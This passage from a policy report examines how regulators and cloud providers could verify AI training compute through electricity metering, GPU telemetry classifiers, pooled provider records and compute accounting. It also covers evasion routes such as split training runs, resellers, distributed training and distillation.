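The choice of power figure also affects electricity checks. For a cluster of 20,000 H100s training for 90 days, Newkirk and colleagues' model predicts that the site will use 49 GWh, while the server rating gives 68 GWh. An auditor who expected 68 GWh would not notice if the operator ran almost 8,000 additional, undeclared H100s.

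Electricity data can also set an upper limit on how much computing a site could have done. If a building used 1 GWh, and all of it powered H100s running at peak speed and full rated power, the chips could have performed about 5 × 10^24 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, which is half the EU threshold. Cooling, other processors and idle time would reduce that total. However, the limit needs a margin, because engineers can lower a chip's speed and voltage to get more operations from each kilowatt-hour. An auditor also has to assume the most efficient chips and the smallest number format that the site might have used.

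An upper limit on the site's computing is also an upper limit on each customer's, but it may be far too high to be useful. If two developers each rent half of a building, the meter shows only their combined use. Splitting the total in proportion to their GPU-hours would assume that both developers' chips drew the same average power, but one developer's may have sat idle while the other's trained a model. Rack readings solve this if each customer has its own racks and the provider recorded which racks each customer had. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that site power alone also doesn't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

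### Readings from outside the data centre

Utility meter data is most useful when the developer is also the cloud provider, as at Google, because the firm can't easily change the utility's billing records. Parshall estimates that about 85% of commercial meters in the United States record electricity use every 15 minutes or every hour, which would let an auditor compare electricity use with the dates of a reported run.

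An inspector could also install a separate meter. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, propose clamping one onto a cable that supplies a rack or a building, so that nobody has to trust the operator's equipment. They aim to recognise training from fast changes in power, which requires at least two readings a second, more than an ordinary billing meter provides.

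Utility data can also point to computers that nobody has declared. Parshall asked whether an electricity company could find a cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would exempt from registration. With cooling, such a cluster draws about 26 kW, as much as 20 American households. It runs day and night, while most businesses use far less power when they are closed. In a sample of buildings that averaged at least 50 kW, only 0.8% had a similarly flat pattern of use.

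Electricity companies already search for hidden loads of this size. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 GWh a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that each site drew 20 to 40 kW. The utility BC Hydro compared the power entering each part of its network with the total on customers' meters, and traced the difference. It eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

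A cluster hidden behind the meter of a factory is much harder to find. Parshall assumes that a host using at least five times as much power as the cluster could conceal it, and concludes that governments would have to inspect sites in person. In many of the scenarios this would take around 30,000 inspections a year, about as many as the US workplace safety agency carries out. Fewer sites could conceal a very large cluster. Completing a run of 10^27 FLOP within two years would take about 20,000 H100s and 32 MW, and only about fifty American industrial sites use enough power to conceal that. The analysis leaves out clusters with their own power supply, which is a serious omission because some data centres now generate electricity on site.

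### What governments collect

The EU has the most developed reporting scheme. Under its Energy Efficiency Directive and a 2024 regulation, data centres with at least 500 kW of installed computing equipment report to a European database every year. They report the building's total electricity use and the amount used by computers, which give the PUE when the first is divided by the second, as well as floor area, water use and waste heat. The public part of the database contains only national and EU-wide totals. The directive also requires operators to publish some information themselves, but exempts trade secrets.

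Under the AI Act's documentation duty, the AI Office can ask for an energy figure for each general-purpose model. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) observes that mandates like this focus on training, even though data processing and everyday use also need better reporting. That focus helps when checking a training run, but a developer who doesn't know the energy consumption may estimate it from the computing resources used. The AI Office could then receive compute and energy figures that agree only because the developer calculated one from the other, as Meta does. A measured figure would be much more useful, so the Office would have to ask whether the figure it received was measured or estimated.

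The United States is at an earlier stage. In March 2026 the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistics agency, began voluntary pilot surveys in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC. It identified 196 companies and asked each about at least one data centre. In an April letter, EIA told Senator Elizabeth Warren that the topics included annual electricity use, on-site generation, PUE and server information, and that it planned a mandatory national survey.

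EIA proposed that survey on 27 November 2026. According to Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), it would cover data centres designed for at least 1 MW of computing equipment, and EIA expects about 1,400 responses a year. The notice doesn't specify whether answering would be compulsory. The public can comment until 26 January 2027. EIA intends to publish only aggregate figures. The survey's confidentiality law restricts the answers to statistical uses, so EIA could not give a site's response to an agency investigating a developer.

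Congress may add a source that doesn't depend on data centres' own answers. According to 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), on 1 December 2026 it passed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which requires EIA to include computing sites in Form 861, its annual survey of electricity companies. Federal energy regulators have also approved a requirement that utilities supply a register of customers that draw 50 MW or more. A site of that size could power about 45,000 H100s, enough to reach the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP in about two months at 40% utilisation. A regulator could therefore use the register to choose which sites to investigate.

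These schemes cover sites small enough to be relevant. At NVIDIA's server rating, 1 MW of equipment is about 780 H100s, which would take roughly a year to perform 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The European minimum is lower, at 500 kW. But neither scheme is detailed enough to check a training run. A regulator can't use a building's annual total to confirm that one customer used 7 million GPU-hours between March and May, and the AI Act's figure for a single model may not come from a meter. To make that check, the regulator would need dated readings for the racks that ran the job and the provider's record of who was renting them.

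## Can usage data show that a customer is training a model?

A bill can't show whether a customer is training a model, because a chip costs the same per hour for training as for answering users' questions. Telemetry is more likely to show it, because training involves work that inference doesn't, and that work affects how much power a chip draws and how it uses its memory. In small experiments, software that looks for these patterns has correctly distinguished training from other work about 97% to 98% of the time. At that rate, a provider with thousands of customers would get many false alarms. There also doesn't appear to be a published test on a cluster large enough to train a leading model.

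### How training differs from inference

A language model only has to run data forward through its parameters to answer a question. It first processes the whole prompt, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. It then generates the answer one token at a time, at a speed that depends mostly on how fast the chip can read its memory.

Training repeats a three-part cycle. The forward pass makes predictions, the backward pass calculates how each parameter should change, and the update changes the parameters. The update involves little arithmetic and a lot of memory traffic, so the chip's power draw usually dips during this step. When many chips train one model, they also exchange results in every cycle, and they draw less power while waiting for each other.

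Rahman and Tajdari argue that training on a given number of tokens must use about three times as much energy as inference on the same number, because the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. A provider can't apply that rule directly, because it doesn't know how many tokens the customer processed. A chip drawing 600 W for an hour could be training on some text or processing three times as much text in users' prompts.

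A single average reading isn't enough to show whether a customer is training a model either. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100 and calculated how many operations the chip performed for each byte of data it moved. In 101 of them (35%), the ratio was within the range they had found for training. They therefore looked at how the readings changed over time.

### Starting with size

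Heim and colleagues suggest starting with a coarse test that needs only billing data. A customer that rents tens of thousands of accelerators on one fast network is more likely than most to be training a large model, and the length of the rental shows whether a run above the legal threshold was possible. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, a customer would need about 3,300 H100s to perform 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. With 1,000 H100s, it would need almost ten months.

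This test is better at ruling customers out than at identifying training, because a company may also rent thousands of linked chips to serve a popular model.

For the customers that remain, Heim and colleagues list several signs they expected of the largest training runs in 2024. The chips would be busy at a fairly constant rate, exchange data in regular patterns, and have little contact with the internet. A chatbot service should look different, because its load rises and falls with the number of users and every answer has to leave the data centre. But a developer generating synthetic data or running a long evaluation may also keep its chips steadily busy with little outside traffic, so these signs can't identify training on their own.

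### Asking the customer first

Heim and colleagues combine these checks with the customer's own account of its work. Their example process has four steps:

1. The provider lists the types of cluster it offers that could train a leading model efficiently.
2. It runs known workloads on each type, or simulates them, and records the readings.
3. It uses the recordings to set thresholds or to build a classifier, which is software that learns from labelled examples how to sort new ones.
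4. When a customer wants such a cluster, the provider verifies its identity, asks what it plans to run, and checks the answer against the readings. Staff follow up on unclear cases.

The second step could be expensive. At $2 an hour, one day of training on 3,300 H100s costs about $160,000 in chip time, and the provider would need many such recordings. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers with similar hardware pool their data.

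If a developer declares a training run, the provider only has to check its size. The provider needs the classifier mainly for large customers that say they are doing something else.

### What the experiments found

When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, the best-known evidence came from a supercomputer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques* (2022), Weiss, McDonald and colleagues used seven GPU readings from 3,430 deep-learning jobs to identify the type of model each job involved. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) lists ten types, including models for images, language and networks of linked data. Weiss and colleagues did not test whether the readings could distinguish training from inference, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still cites their experiment as showing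 95% accuracy in identifying AI training.

Weiss and colleagues improved on an earlier accuracy of 90% by summarising each job from start to finish instead of taking one short sample. Their test may have been easier than it looks because some jobs used several GPUs and the researchers divided their data by GPU, so readings from the same job could appear in both the classifier's training data and the test data. Heim and colleagues add that the MIT researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, on few types of hardware, and that real customers' work would vary more.

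In 2026, Rahman and Tajdari tested the relevant distinction, between training and all other work. They made 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, and took the nine standard readings once a second. Training made up 867 of the runs, inference 352, and other work, such as scientific simulation, video processing and cryptocurrency mining, 185. They split the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features for each, including how much the power varied and whether it rose and fell regularly. They then used a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, to label each window as training or not.

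The classifier was right for 98.2% of windows. It flagged 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. These figures cover both ordinary and disguised training. The researchers kept all windows from a run together, so the classifier was never tested on a run it had been trained on. It was nearly as accurate with five-second windows, at 98.15%.

The method also worked on unfamiliar chips. When Rahman and Tajdari built the classifier from eight of the GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it was at least 99% accurate every time. A classifier built from a single GPU model did much worse on some of the others. A provider with a varied stock of chips may therefore not have to build a new classifier for each new NVIDIA product. The method is still untested on Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

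All of this assumes that nobody has falsified the readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around an H200's power cable, where the customer's software can't alter the measurement. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Saleh K. (2026) looked for timing and memory signals that might work when neither the computer nor the chip can be trusted.

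Gargiulo and Kulp took 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even though none of the language models in the test were in its training data. Always guessing the most common class would have been right 55% of the time. The parameter update was the clearest sign of training. The probe took about 10 million readings a second, but accuracy was still about 95% when the researchers kept only one reading in 256.

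Their inference recordings only cover models reading prompts, not generating answers. Reading prompts is probably harder to tell apart from training than generating answers is, because it closely resembles the forward pass in training. Still, a classifier meant for chatbot services should have examples of both. Rahman and Tajdari included text generation, but they list services with many simultaneous users among the gaps in their data.

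Every training recording that Gargiulo and Kulp made also included at least one complete update. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives one to ten seconds as the usual length of a training cycle on H100s, so a five-second recording of a large run might contain no update. A provider could avoid this problem by recording for longer.

Deliberate disguise lowers detection rates in some of these experiments, usually at a cost in training speed.

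### Checking work against a declaration

A provider could instead check whether the chip is doing what the customer declared. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested this on one H200 running a small language model. The method records the chip's current while it does only the declared work, then raises an alarm whenever the current looks different, so it needs no examples of training to learn from.

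The monitor detected all 188 episodes of undeclared training that Kimpson scored, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was busy for only about half an hour of that time, so the experiment provides little evidence about false alarms on a busy service. Even at that rate, a provider that monitored each chip separately in a cluster of 3,300 would get about 375 false alarms an hour.

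The recordings of declared work also have to be complete. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of them, the monitor flagged every window of prompt reading. In a rougher check, the monitor used recordings from one day and flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days, so Kimpson recommends recording over several sessions. A company that often changes the models it serves would have to keep supplying new recordings.

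An alarm from this monitor means that the work was undeclared, and the alarm was on almost constantly while the chip did ordinary non-AI computing. The monitor would suit a treaty or an export licence that limits a customer to named tasks. It suits an ordinary cloud contract less well, since those customers pay to run what they like.

Kimpson also tried two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp published. One labelled all of the declared prompt reading as training, and the other labelled only 2.4% of it as training. Kimpson used different equipment and a different model, so this wasn't a repeat of their experiment. But a provider that installs somebody else's classifier will be in much the same position, so it can't assume the classifier will be as accurate as published.

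### False alarms among 10,000 workloads

Suppose a provider runs 10,000 workloads in a month and 100 of them are training. If Rahman and Tajdari's rates applied to whole workloads, the classifier would flag about 99 of the 100. It would also flag 3.06% of the other 9,900, or about 303, so only about a quarter of the flagged workloads would be training.

In Rahman and Tajdari's own data, 97% of alarms were correct. The classifier is the same, but 62% of their runs were training, compared with 1% of this provider's workloads. When training is this rare, even a small error rate on other workloads can produce more false alarms than true ones.

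Checking only the workloads that are large enough to matter changes this a great deal. The table below uses invented workload counts. Of the 10,000 workloads, 100 are large, and 40 of those are training. The last row leaves out 38 large training runs that customers have declared.

| Workloads the provider checks | Number | Training | True alarms | False alarms | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
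| All | 10,000 | 100 | 99 | 303 | 1 in 4 |
| Large ones | 100 | 40 | 40 | 2 | 19 in 20 |
| Large ones not declared as training | 62 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 in 2 |

The size filter helps because training is much more common among large rentals. Declarations reduce the alarms from 42 to four, but half of those four are false, because most of the customers that were training have already said so. Staff can call four customers a month to ask whether they are training a model, but reporting all four to a regulator as suspected violations would be a mistake. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if the provider reports every alarm.

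The provider can also adjust the classifier, which gives each window a probability of being training. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for secret training to accept more false alarms, and a cloud company to prefer fewer, to avoid wrongly accusing its customers. A law that requires classification would have to set the acceptable error rates or let the provider choose them.

The arithmetic above treats each workload as one decision, but Rahman and Tajdari measured errors per 30-second window. A month-long inference job contains 86,400 windows, so a 3.06% error rate would produce about 2,600 false alarms. A provider that acted on every flagged window would therefore investigate practically every customer running long inference jobs.

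A provider could instead act only when most of a job's windows are flagged as training. If errors were scattered at random, almost no inference job would reach that level. But errors may be concentrated in certain kinds of work. One published classifier, for example, always misclassified prompt reading. Watching such a job for longer would only repeat the mistake. To predict the number of false alarms, a provider would need error rates for whole jobs of the kind its large customers run.

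### From eight chips to tens of thousands

Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight GPUs at once, all in one server, and Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson each used one GPU. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger runs to remain easy to recognise because the chips have to communicate so much.

Research on data centre power supports this. *EasyRider* (2026) explains that an ordinary cloud data centre runs millions of small jobs, so its total power use changes slowly. In a large training run, the chips work in step, and the cluster can drop 80% to 95% of its load in a fraction of a second, every few seconds. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* calculates a swing of about 67 MW for 100,000 H100s.

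Such swings can be measured from outside the building. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted* (2026) describes a year of grid measurements by Dominion, an American electricity company, that showed a cycle repeating about every 2.5 seconds. The review attributes the cycle to AI computing, though it was first mistaken for a fault in the grid's stability.

Kimpson and colleagues designed a detector for this rhythm and tested it on simulated data-centre power. In five-minute windows, it found at least 96% of undisguised training runs and gave false alarms in 1% of windows without a large run. A day has 288 such windows, so a building with no large run would get about three false alarms daily. By combining the evidence from a whole day, the researchers reduced this to three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

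The simulated training is reasonably well grounded. It alternates between computing and communicating, and *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites measurements in which computing takes up 55% to 80% of each cycle. The false-alarm rate depends on the simulated inference, which is less well grounded because Kimpson and colleagues had to design it themselves and didn't check it against real measurements.

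Workloads other than training can also show regular cycles. Kimpson and colleagues mention bulk evaluations, which repeat the same steps on many chips, and servers that only read prompts. They also found a regular cycle in the power management of a single A100, though they expect such cycles to partly cancel out across thousands of chips.

The rhythm may also be missing for innocent reasons. Large power swings strain electrical equipment, so operators have begun to smooth them. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) reports that smoothing software completely removed the training pulses from the power draw of a very large cluster. The absence of pulses is therefore weak evidence that nobody is training a model.

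These studies suggest that large training runs are probably recognisable, but they don't give an error rate for a real cluster. Kimpson and colleagues plan to measure a real multi-GPU system but did not have the equipment in October 2026. Cloud providers have the equipment and could run the test on their own clusters, with customers who agree to say what they were running. They would have to repeat the test from time to time, because Heim and colleagues expect the patterns to change as developers adopt new algorithms and chips.

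### Training that looks like inference

Rahman and Tajdari's list of ordinary training runs doesn't include reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at problems. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer's software updates the parameters to make good ones more likely. While the model is generating attempts, the chips do the same work as when it answers users.

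If generation takes 80% of the time, a classifier might label only a fifth of the windows as training. The labels would correctly describe what the chips were doing, but a provider that waits until most windows are flagged would miss the run. If the developer generates attempts on one group of chips and updates the parameters on another, the first group may show no sign of training. Network traffic might connect the two groups, since the second has to send the new parameters to the first, but none of these experiments tested that.

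### What a correct alarm leaves open

Even a correct alarm doesn't show that the customer has made a new model. Kimpson included a run that calculated every update and then discarded it, and the monitor flagged the whole run, as it did real training. Telemetry contains nothing about the training data, so a provider couldn't have used it to apply the lower threshold that Executive Order 14110 set for models trained on biological sequences. Telemetry also can't show whether a model is meant for translation or hacking, or how good it is at either.

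Each of the two hypothetical developers used 12 million H100-hours. If all their failed experiments were training runs, each spent 8 million of those hours on training, and a perfect classifier would put each developer's training compute at 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP. That is much closer to either developer's legal total than an estimate based on the whole bill.

But the developers generated different amounts of synthetic data, so one legal total was above the EU threshold and the other was below it. Although the classifier would label every hour of both developers' work correctly, the provider still couldn't tell which of them had to notify the Commission.

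## Which training and which risks do the records miss?

A cloud provider's records can be accurate and still miss a model that a regulator would want to know about. The developer may have trained the model on its own chips, so no outside firm billed for the computing. It may also have divided the work among several providers whose records nobody combines. Some dangerous models take so little compute to train that they fall below every threshold.

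### Chips without an outside bill

Epoch AI estimated how much compute five leading developers were using in December 2025. It compared different kinds of chip by converting them into H100-equivalents, based on their peak speed with 8-bit numbers.

| Developer | Median estimate (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Who owns the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Cloud partners, mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
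| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Cloud partners, mainly Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Its parent, SpaceX |

Three of the five developers use a parent company's chips. On the median estimates, they account for about 52% of the five developers' computing, so roughly half of that computing produces no invoice from another firm. The range for Google DeepMind is the widest because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips among the lab, its cloud customers and its other AI products.

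Even when a developer rents computing from another company, the two may not be fully independent. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI. Such investments give a provider a reason to avoid reporting its customer. A commentary in Tech Policy Press also points out that when a provider pays for a start-up's cloud use in advance, the usage figures no longer reflect a sale between independent parties. This affects measures of spending more than measures of computation, because a chip-hour paid for with the provider's own credits provides the same computation as any other. Spending is a poor guide to computation in any case. Anthropic reportedly spent 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, yet a leaked OpenAI memo put Anthropic's power capacity at the end of the year at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*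 (2026) suggests that Anthropic's chips may have been cheaper, or that most of its growth came late in the year.

SpaceX has the opposite conflict of interest. It trains its own models and also rents chips to Anthropic and Google, so some of the records on Anthropic's training would come from a competitor.

OpenAI may also come to own more of its chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* describes a site under construction where Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, so Oracle at least has an inventory. But The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy Data Center* reports that OpenAI may install about 300 MW of chips of its own design in a building leased from SB Energy, which the Japanese investor SoftBank mostly owns. In August, Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026) had reported a much larger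 lease from the same company. As with other leases of whole buildings, the landlord may have no record of chip-hours. At the rate used earlier for a 50 MW site, 300 MW would power about 270,000 H100s, enough to reach 10^26 FLOP in about 11 days at 40% utilisation.

### Accounting for everything a cluster did

One response is to treat an in-house lab as a customer. The parent company's cloud division would record which chips the lab used and when, just as it does for renters. This should take little extra work, since a company with a million chips has to allocate them somehow, and it would settle uncertainties like the one behind Epoch AI's wide range of estimates for Google DeepMind. However, the company would be keeping the records used to check its own lab's compliance.

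*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter check, designed for treaties between states that don't trust each other. A data centre declares its large users and how much computing each one did. Inspectors check that the list leaves out nothing large, which the paper calls compute accounting. To do this, the inspectors estimate the whole cluster's computing from sensors such as power meters, and rerun parts of the declared jobs on separate chips that both sides trust to test the declarations. Any computing that the declared jobs don't explain could be a hidden training run.

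Suppose a cluster has 50,000 H100s, which provide 108 million chip-hours in 90 days. The operator declares 70 million hours for answering users, 30 million for training and experiments, and 6 million for idle or broken chips, which leaves 2 million unexplained. Even at peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, 2 million hours amount to only 7.1 × 10^24 FLOP, too little for a run above the EU threshold. But if the same gap appears every quarter, it adds up to 8 million hours in a year, or 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Inspectors would have to carry the unexplained hours forward from one period to the next.

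The sum also depends on operators declaring their jobs honestly. An operator that overstated the chip-hours spent serving users by 10% could hide 7 million chip-hours of training, as many as Meta reports for Llama 3.1 70B. A power meter alone wouldn't reveal this, because the chips would still be working. Baker and colleagues therefore want to rerun some of the declared work, but they list two unsolved problems. First, inspectors need to know how efficiently a given job should run on a given cluster. Otherwise, an operator could claim that a job runs slowly and use the spare capacity for something else. Second, inspectors need ways to detect code and data designed to fool the rerun.

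Baker and colleagues expect that operators will be able to evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress on problems like these. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need less preparation, but their success depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. All of these methods are designed for computing on thousands of chips over several months, not for smaller projects.

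A meter outside the building may help in the meantime. In simulations, Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways an operator might hide the rhythm of training from their detector. Only one worked, hiding training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but a full day of readings still exposed at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small experiments, the disguise also increased the compute a model needed to learn as much by 93% to 267%.

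Erben and colleagues suggest a check that needs no access to the hardware. A regulator could use scaling laws to roughly estimate a model's training compute from its test results. This could expose a large gap between the compute a developer declared and the compute its model's ability implies. But a developer with better algorithms than its competitors would also look as if it had under-reported.

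### One developer behind several accounts

When a developer rents through a reseller, the cloud provider's customer is the reseller. The provider's records show a reseller with 200 clients as one very large customer. If a developer uses five resellers, it looks like five smaller customers or doesn't appear in those records at all. Shenzhen University's purchase went through an intermediary in this way. The obvious remedy is to make resellers keep the same records as providers, as the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 for foreign resellers of American services.

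That remedy works only where the law applies. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would have to enforce its law abroad or rely on other governments. They suggest a voluntary version, in which a developer asks its cloud provider for usage data and submits it as proof of compliance. An honest developer might welcome that option, but the data would cover only the accounts the developer chose to disclose.

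American analysts disagree about how much the US government can already see of activity on commercial clouds. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, argues that unregulated cloud access has the benefit of letting the government see what Chinese technology companies are doing. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) says the government lacks visibility into commercial clouds, and that providers have no binding duty to verify customers or share what they know. CNAS seems closer to the truth, because an American provider may know a great deal about its largest Chinese customers, but the government learns of it only if it asks or the provider volunteers the information.

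A developer can also split its training deliberately. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that modelled the monitoring of cloud customers as a game, in which each side chooses its actions with the other's in mind. The study used the example of BLOOM, an open language model whose training it put at 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and observed that a developer could in theory present that run as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP. Each job would be a tenth of the EU's lower threshold. The study also notes that identity checks don't depend on a compute threshold. They are useful here because someone who knows that all 58 jobs belong to one customer can see how large they are in total.

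### Combining the records

Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that regulators could detect split training by combining the records of all large providers. Their method has four steps:

1. Each provider flags workloads that are large in total operations, operations per second or the speed of the links between machines. If the legal threshold is 10^26 FLOP, they suggest flagging anything above 10^24, so that the parts of a larger run show up.
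2. The providers report the flagged workloads to each other or to a central body, using customer identifiers instead of names.
3. For each customer, the body adds up workloads that ran one after another, and workloads that ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data.
4. If the combined total or the combined rate is above a set limit, somebody inspects the customer.

Rahman and Tajdari object that this relies on every provider recognising training on its own machines. If a customer can disguise its training, the parts never reach the central body. The objection holds for any scheme that needs an accurate classifier, but Seferis and Fist designed theirs to need very little accuracy. They flag workloads by size, and they argue that a disguise can only add activity. Fake internet traffic may make training look like a chatbot, but it doesn't reduce the arithmetic the training requires.

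Seferis and Fist's method also flags every large chatbot. They accept this, arguing that few companies can afford such large workloads and that missing a training run is worse than an unnecessary inspection. An inspector would still have to work out what each flagged customer was doing, so the method postpones classification to a stage where there are fewer cases and the inspector can ask questions.

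### Why the rate matters as well as the total

A check on total compute catches a large training run late, because a developer training towards 10^26 FLOP doesn't pass that figure until the run is nearly over. If the developer changes accounts along the way, no single account may ever come close to it. But the developer's rate of compute use is visible from the first day, and dividing the run into consecutive parts doesn't lower that rate.

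Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants its model within about 18 months, although most large runs take around 100 days. They would set the limit on the rate so low that training the model within it would take at least three years. By then, they argue, the rest of the field would have overtaken the model. The table applies this to a run of 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation.

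| Time to reach 10^26 FLOP | Rate needed (FLOP/s) | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 1.2 × 10^19 | 29,000 |
| 18 months | 2.1 × 10^18 | 5,300 |
| 3 years | 1.1 × 10^18 | 2,700 |

With a limit of 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP/s, any customer using more than about 2,700 H100s would attract attention, even if it split them across accounts. Checking those customers seems manageable. For the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the limit would fall to about 270 H100s, which a university or an ordinary start-up might rent. The method therefore suits the American thresholds much better than the European one.

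The limit on total operations also needs a time limit. A company that runs a modest chatbot on 2,000 H100s stays under the rate limit, but after about four years it will have performed 10^26 operations without training anything. Seferis and Fist's rule would then require an inspection, because exceeding either limit is enough.

### Do the assumptions hold?

Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can host the training of a leading model. OpenAI and Anthropic alone now rent from at least seven: Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon, Google, SpaceX and TensorWave. TensorWave, a specialised GPU cloud, agreed in November 2026 to supply OpenAI with 457 MW of computing over six years, according to Dina (2026), in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*. That is enough power for roughly 400,000 H100s, which could perform 10^26 FLOP in about a week. Although new providers are appearing, the five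 largest owners' share of the world's AI compute has been growing, according to Epoch AI. But Epoch AI also attributes a significant minority of compute to "Other" owners, for which it has no complete breakdown.

A central body could combine thirty reports almost as easily as ten, so for that task Seferis and Fist are right that the exact number of providers isn't important. But they count companies able to host a whole training run. A developer that splits its training needs only companies able to host a part, and there are many more of those. The total will omit usage at any provider that doesn't report, and the smaller providers have the fewest staff to spare for compliance.

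A bigger difficulty is giving each customer the same identifier at every provider. The method adds up each customer's workloads, so two companies with the same secret owner count as two customers. Replacing names with codes protects privacy, but the codes will match across providers only if every provider has traced the customer to the same owner. The accuracy of the totals therefore depends mostly on identity checks, which American law doesn't yet require.

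The method also needs one body to receive the reports, or providers in different countries willing to exchange them. Seferis and Fist consider this requirement the main obstacle and see it as political. A regional version would still be useful, since a developer that had to leave the United States and Europe to avoid detection would have far fewer chips to choose from.

The 18-month assumption fits a company competing to sell the best model, but it fits less well if the developer wants a particular dangerous ability and doesn't mind getting it late. Waiting may even help that developer. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about three each year. At that pace, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, which is below the EU threshold. They recommend revising the limits regularly for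 this reason, but every reduction brings more ordinary customers under scrutiny.

### Training across distant sites

When chips train copies of one model in parallel, they normally exchange updates about as large as the model itself after every step. For a model with 400 billion parameters, each stored as a 16-bit number, one update is about 800 gigabytes. If training took one step every ten seconds for 100 days, a site would send about 690 petabytes. This is why developers put their chips in one place and connect them with very fast links.

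Newer methods let each site work alone for longer before exchanging updates. Seferis and Fist describe experiments that reduced the traffic about 500-fold with similar results. In the example, that would leave about 1.4 petabytes. A provider could easily measure that much data and might even charge for it. It could be harder to recognise the data as training traffic, because it averages only about 1.3 gigabits per second, a rate that an ordinary backup service might also reach. Seferis and Fist reply that a training run normally has no reason to exchange data with the outside world, and that the exchanges would come at regular intervals.

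The cited experiments in distributed training used only four sites of eight accelerators each and models of at most a billion parameters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions start-ups that have since trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents. The sites training one of these models, INTELLECT-1, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) says recent advances could make it possible to train leading models on scattered hardware.

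The evidence doesn't show that anybody can train a leading model this way, but the gap is narrowing. Seferis and Fist concede that their method would fail if developers could train the parts of a large model almost independently and join them at the end, because there would be hardly any traffic to detect. Researchers have tried this with small models. If it worked for large ones, Seferis and Fist think regulators might need chips that can prove what they have computed. Until such chips were available, the main link between the parts would be their common owner.

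### Abilities that take little training

Better records would not help with a model trained with little compute. Both *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and Erben and colleagues discuss criticism of thresholds by Sara Hooker, an AI researcher who argues that the link between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Small models now often outperform larger, older ones. Erben and colleagues accept that the link has weakened, because developers increasingly improve models by means other than a long first stage of training.

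Distillation is one of those means. A developer could train a "teacher" model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP and use its answers to train a "student" with 10^24. If only the student is put on the market, the Commission's guidelines do not count the teacher's own training, and the student stays below the threshold for systemic risk. A cloud provider's records would show the full 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the remedy is to change the definition rather than the monitoring.

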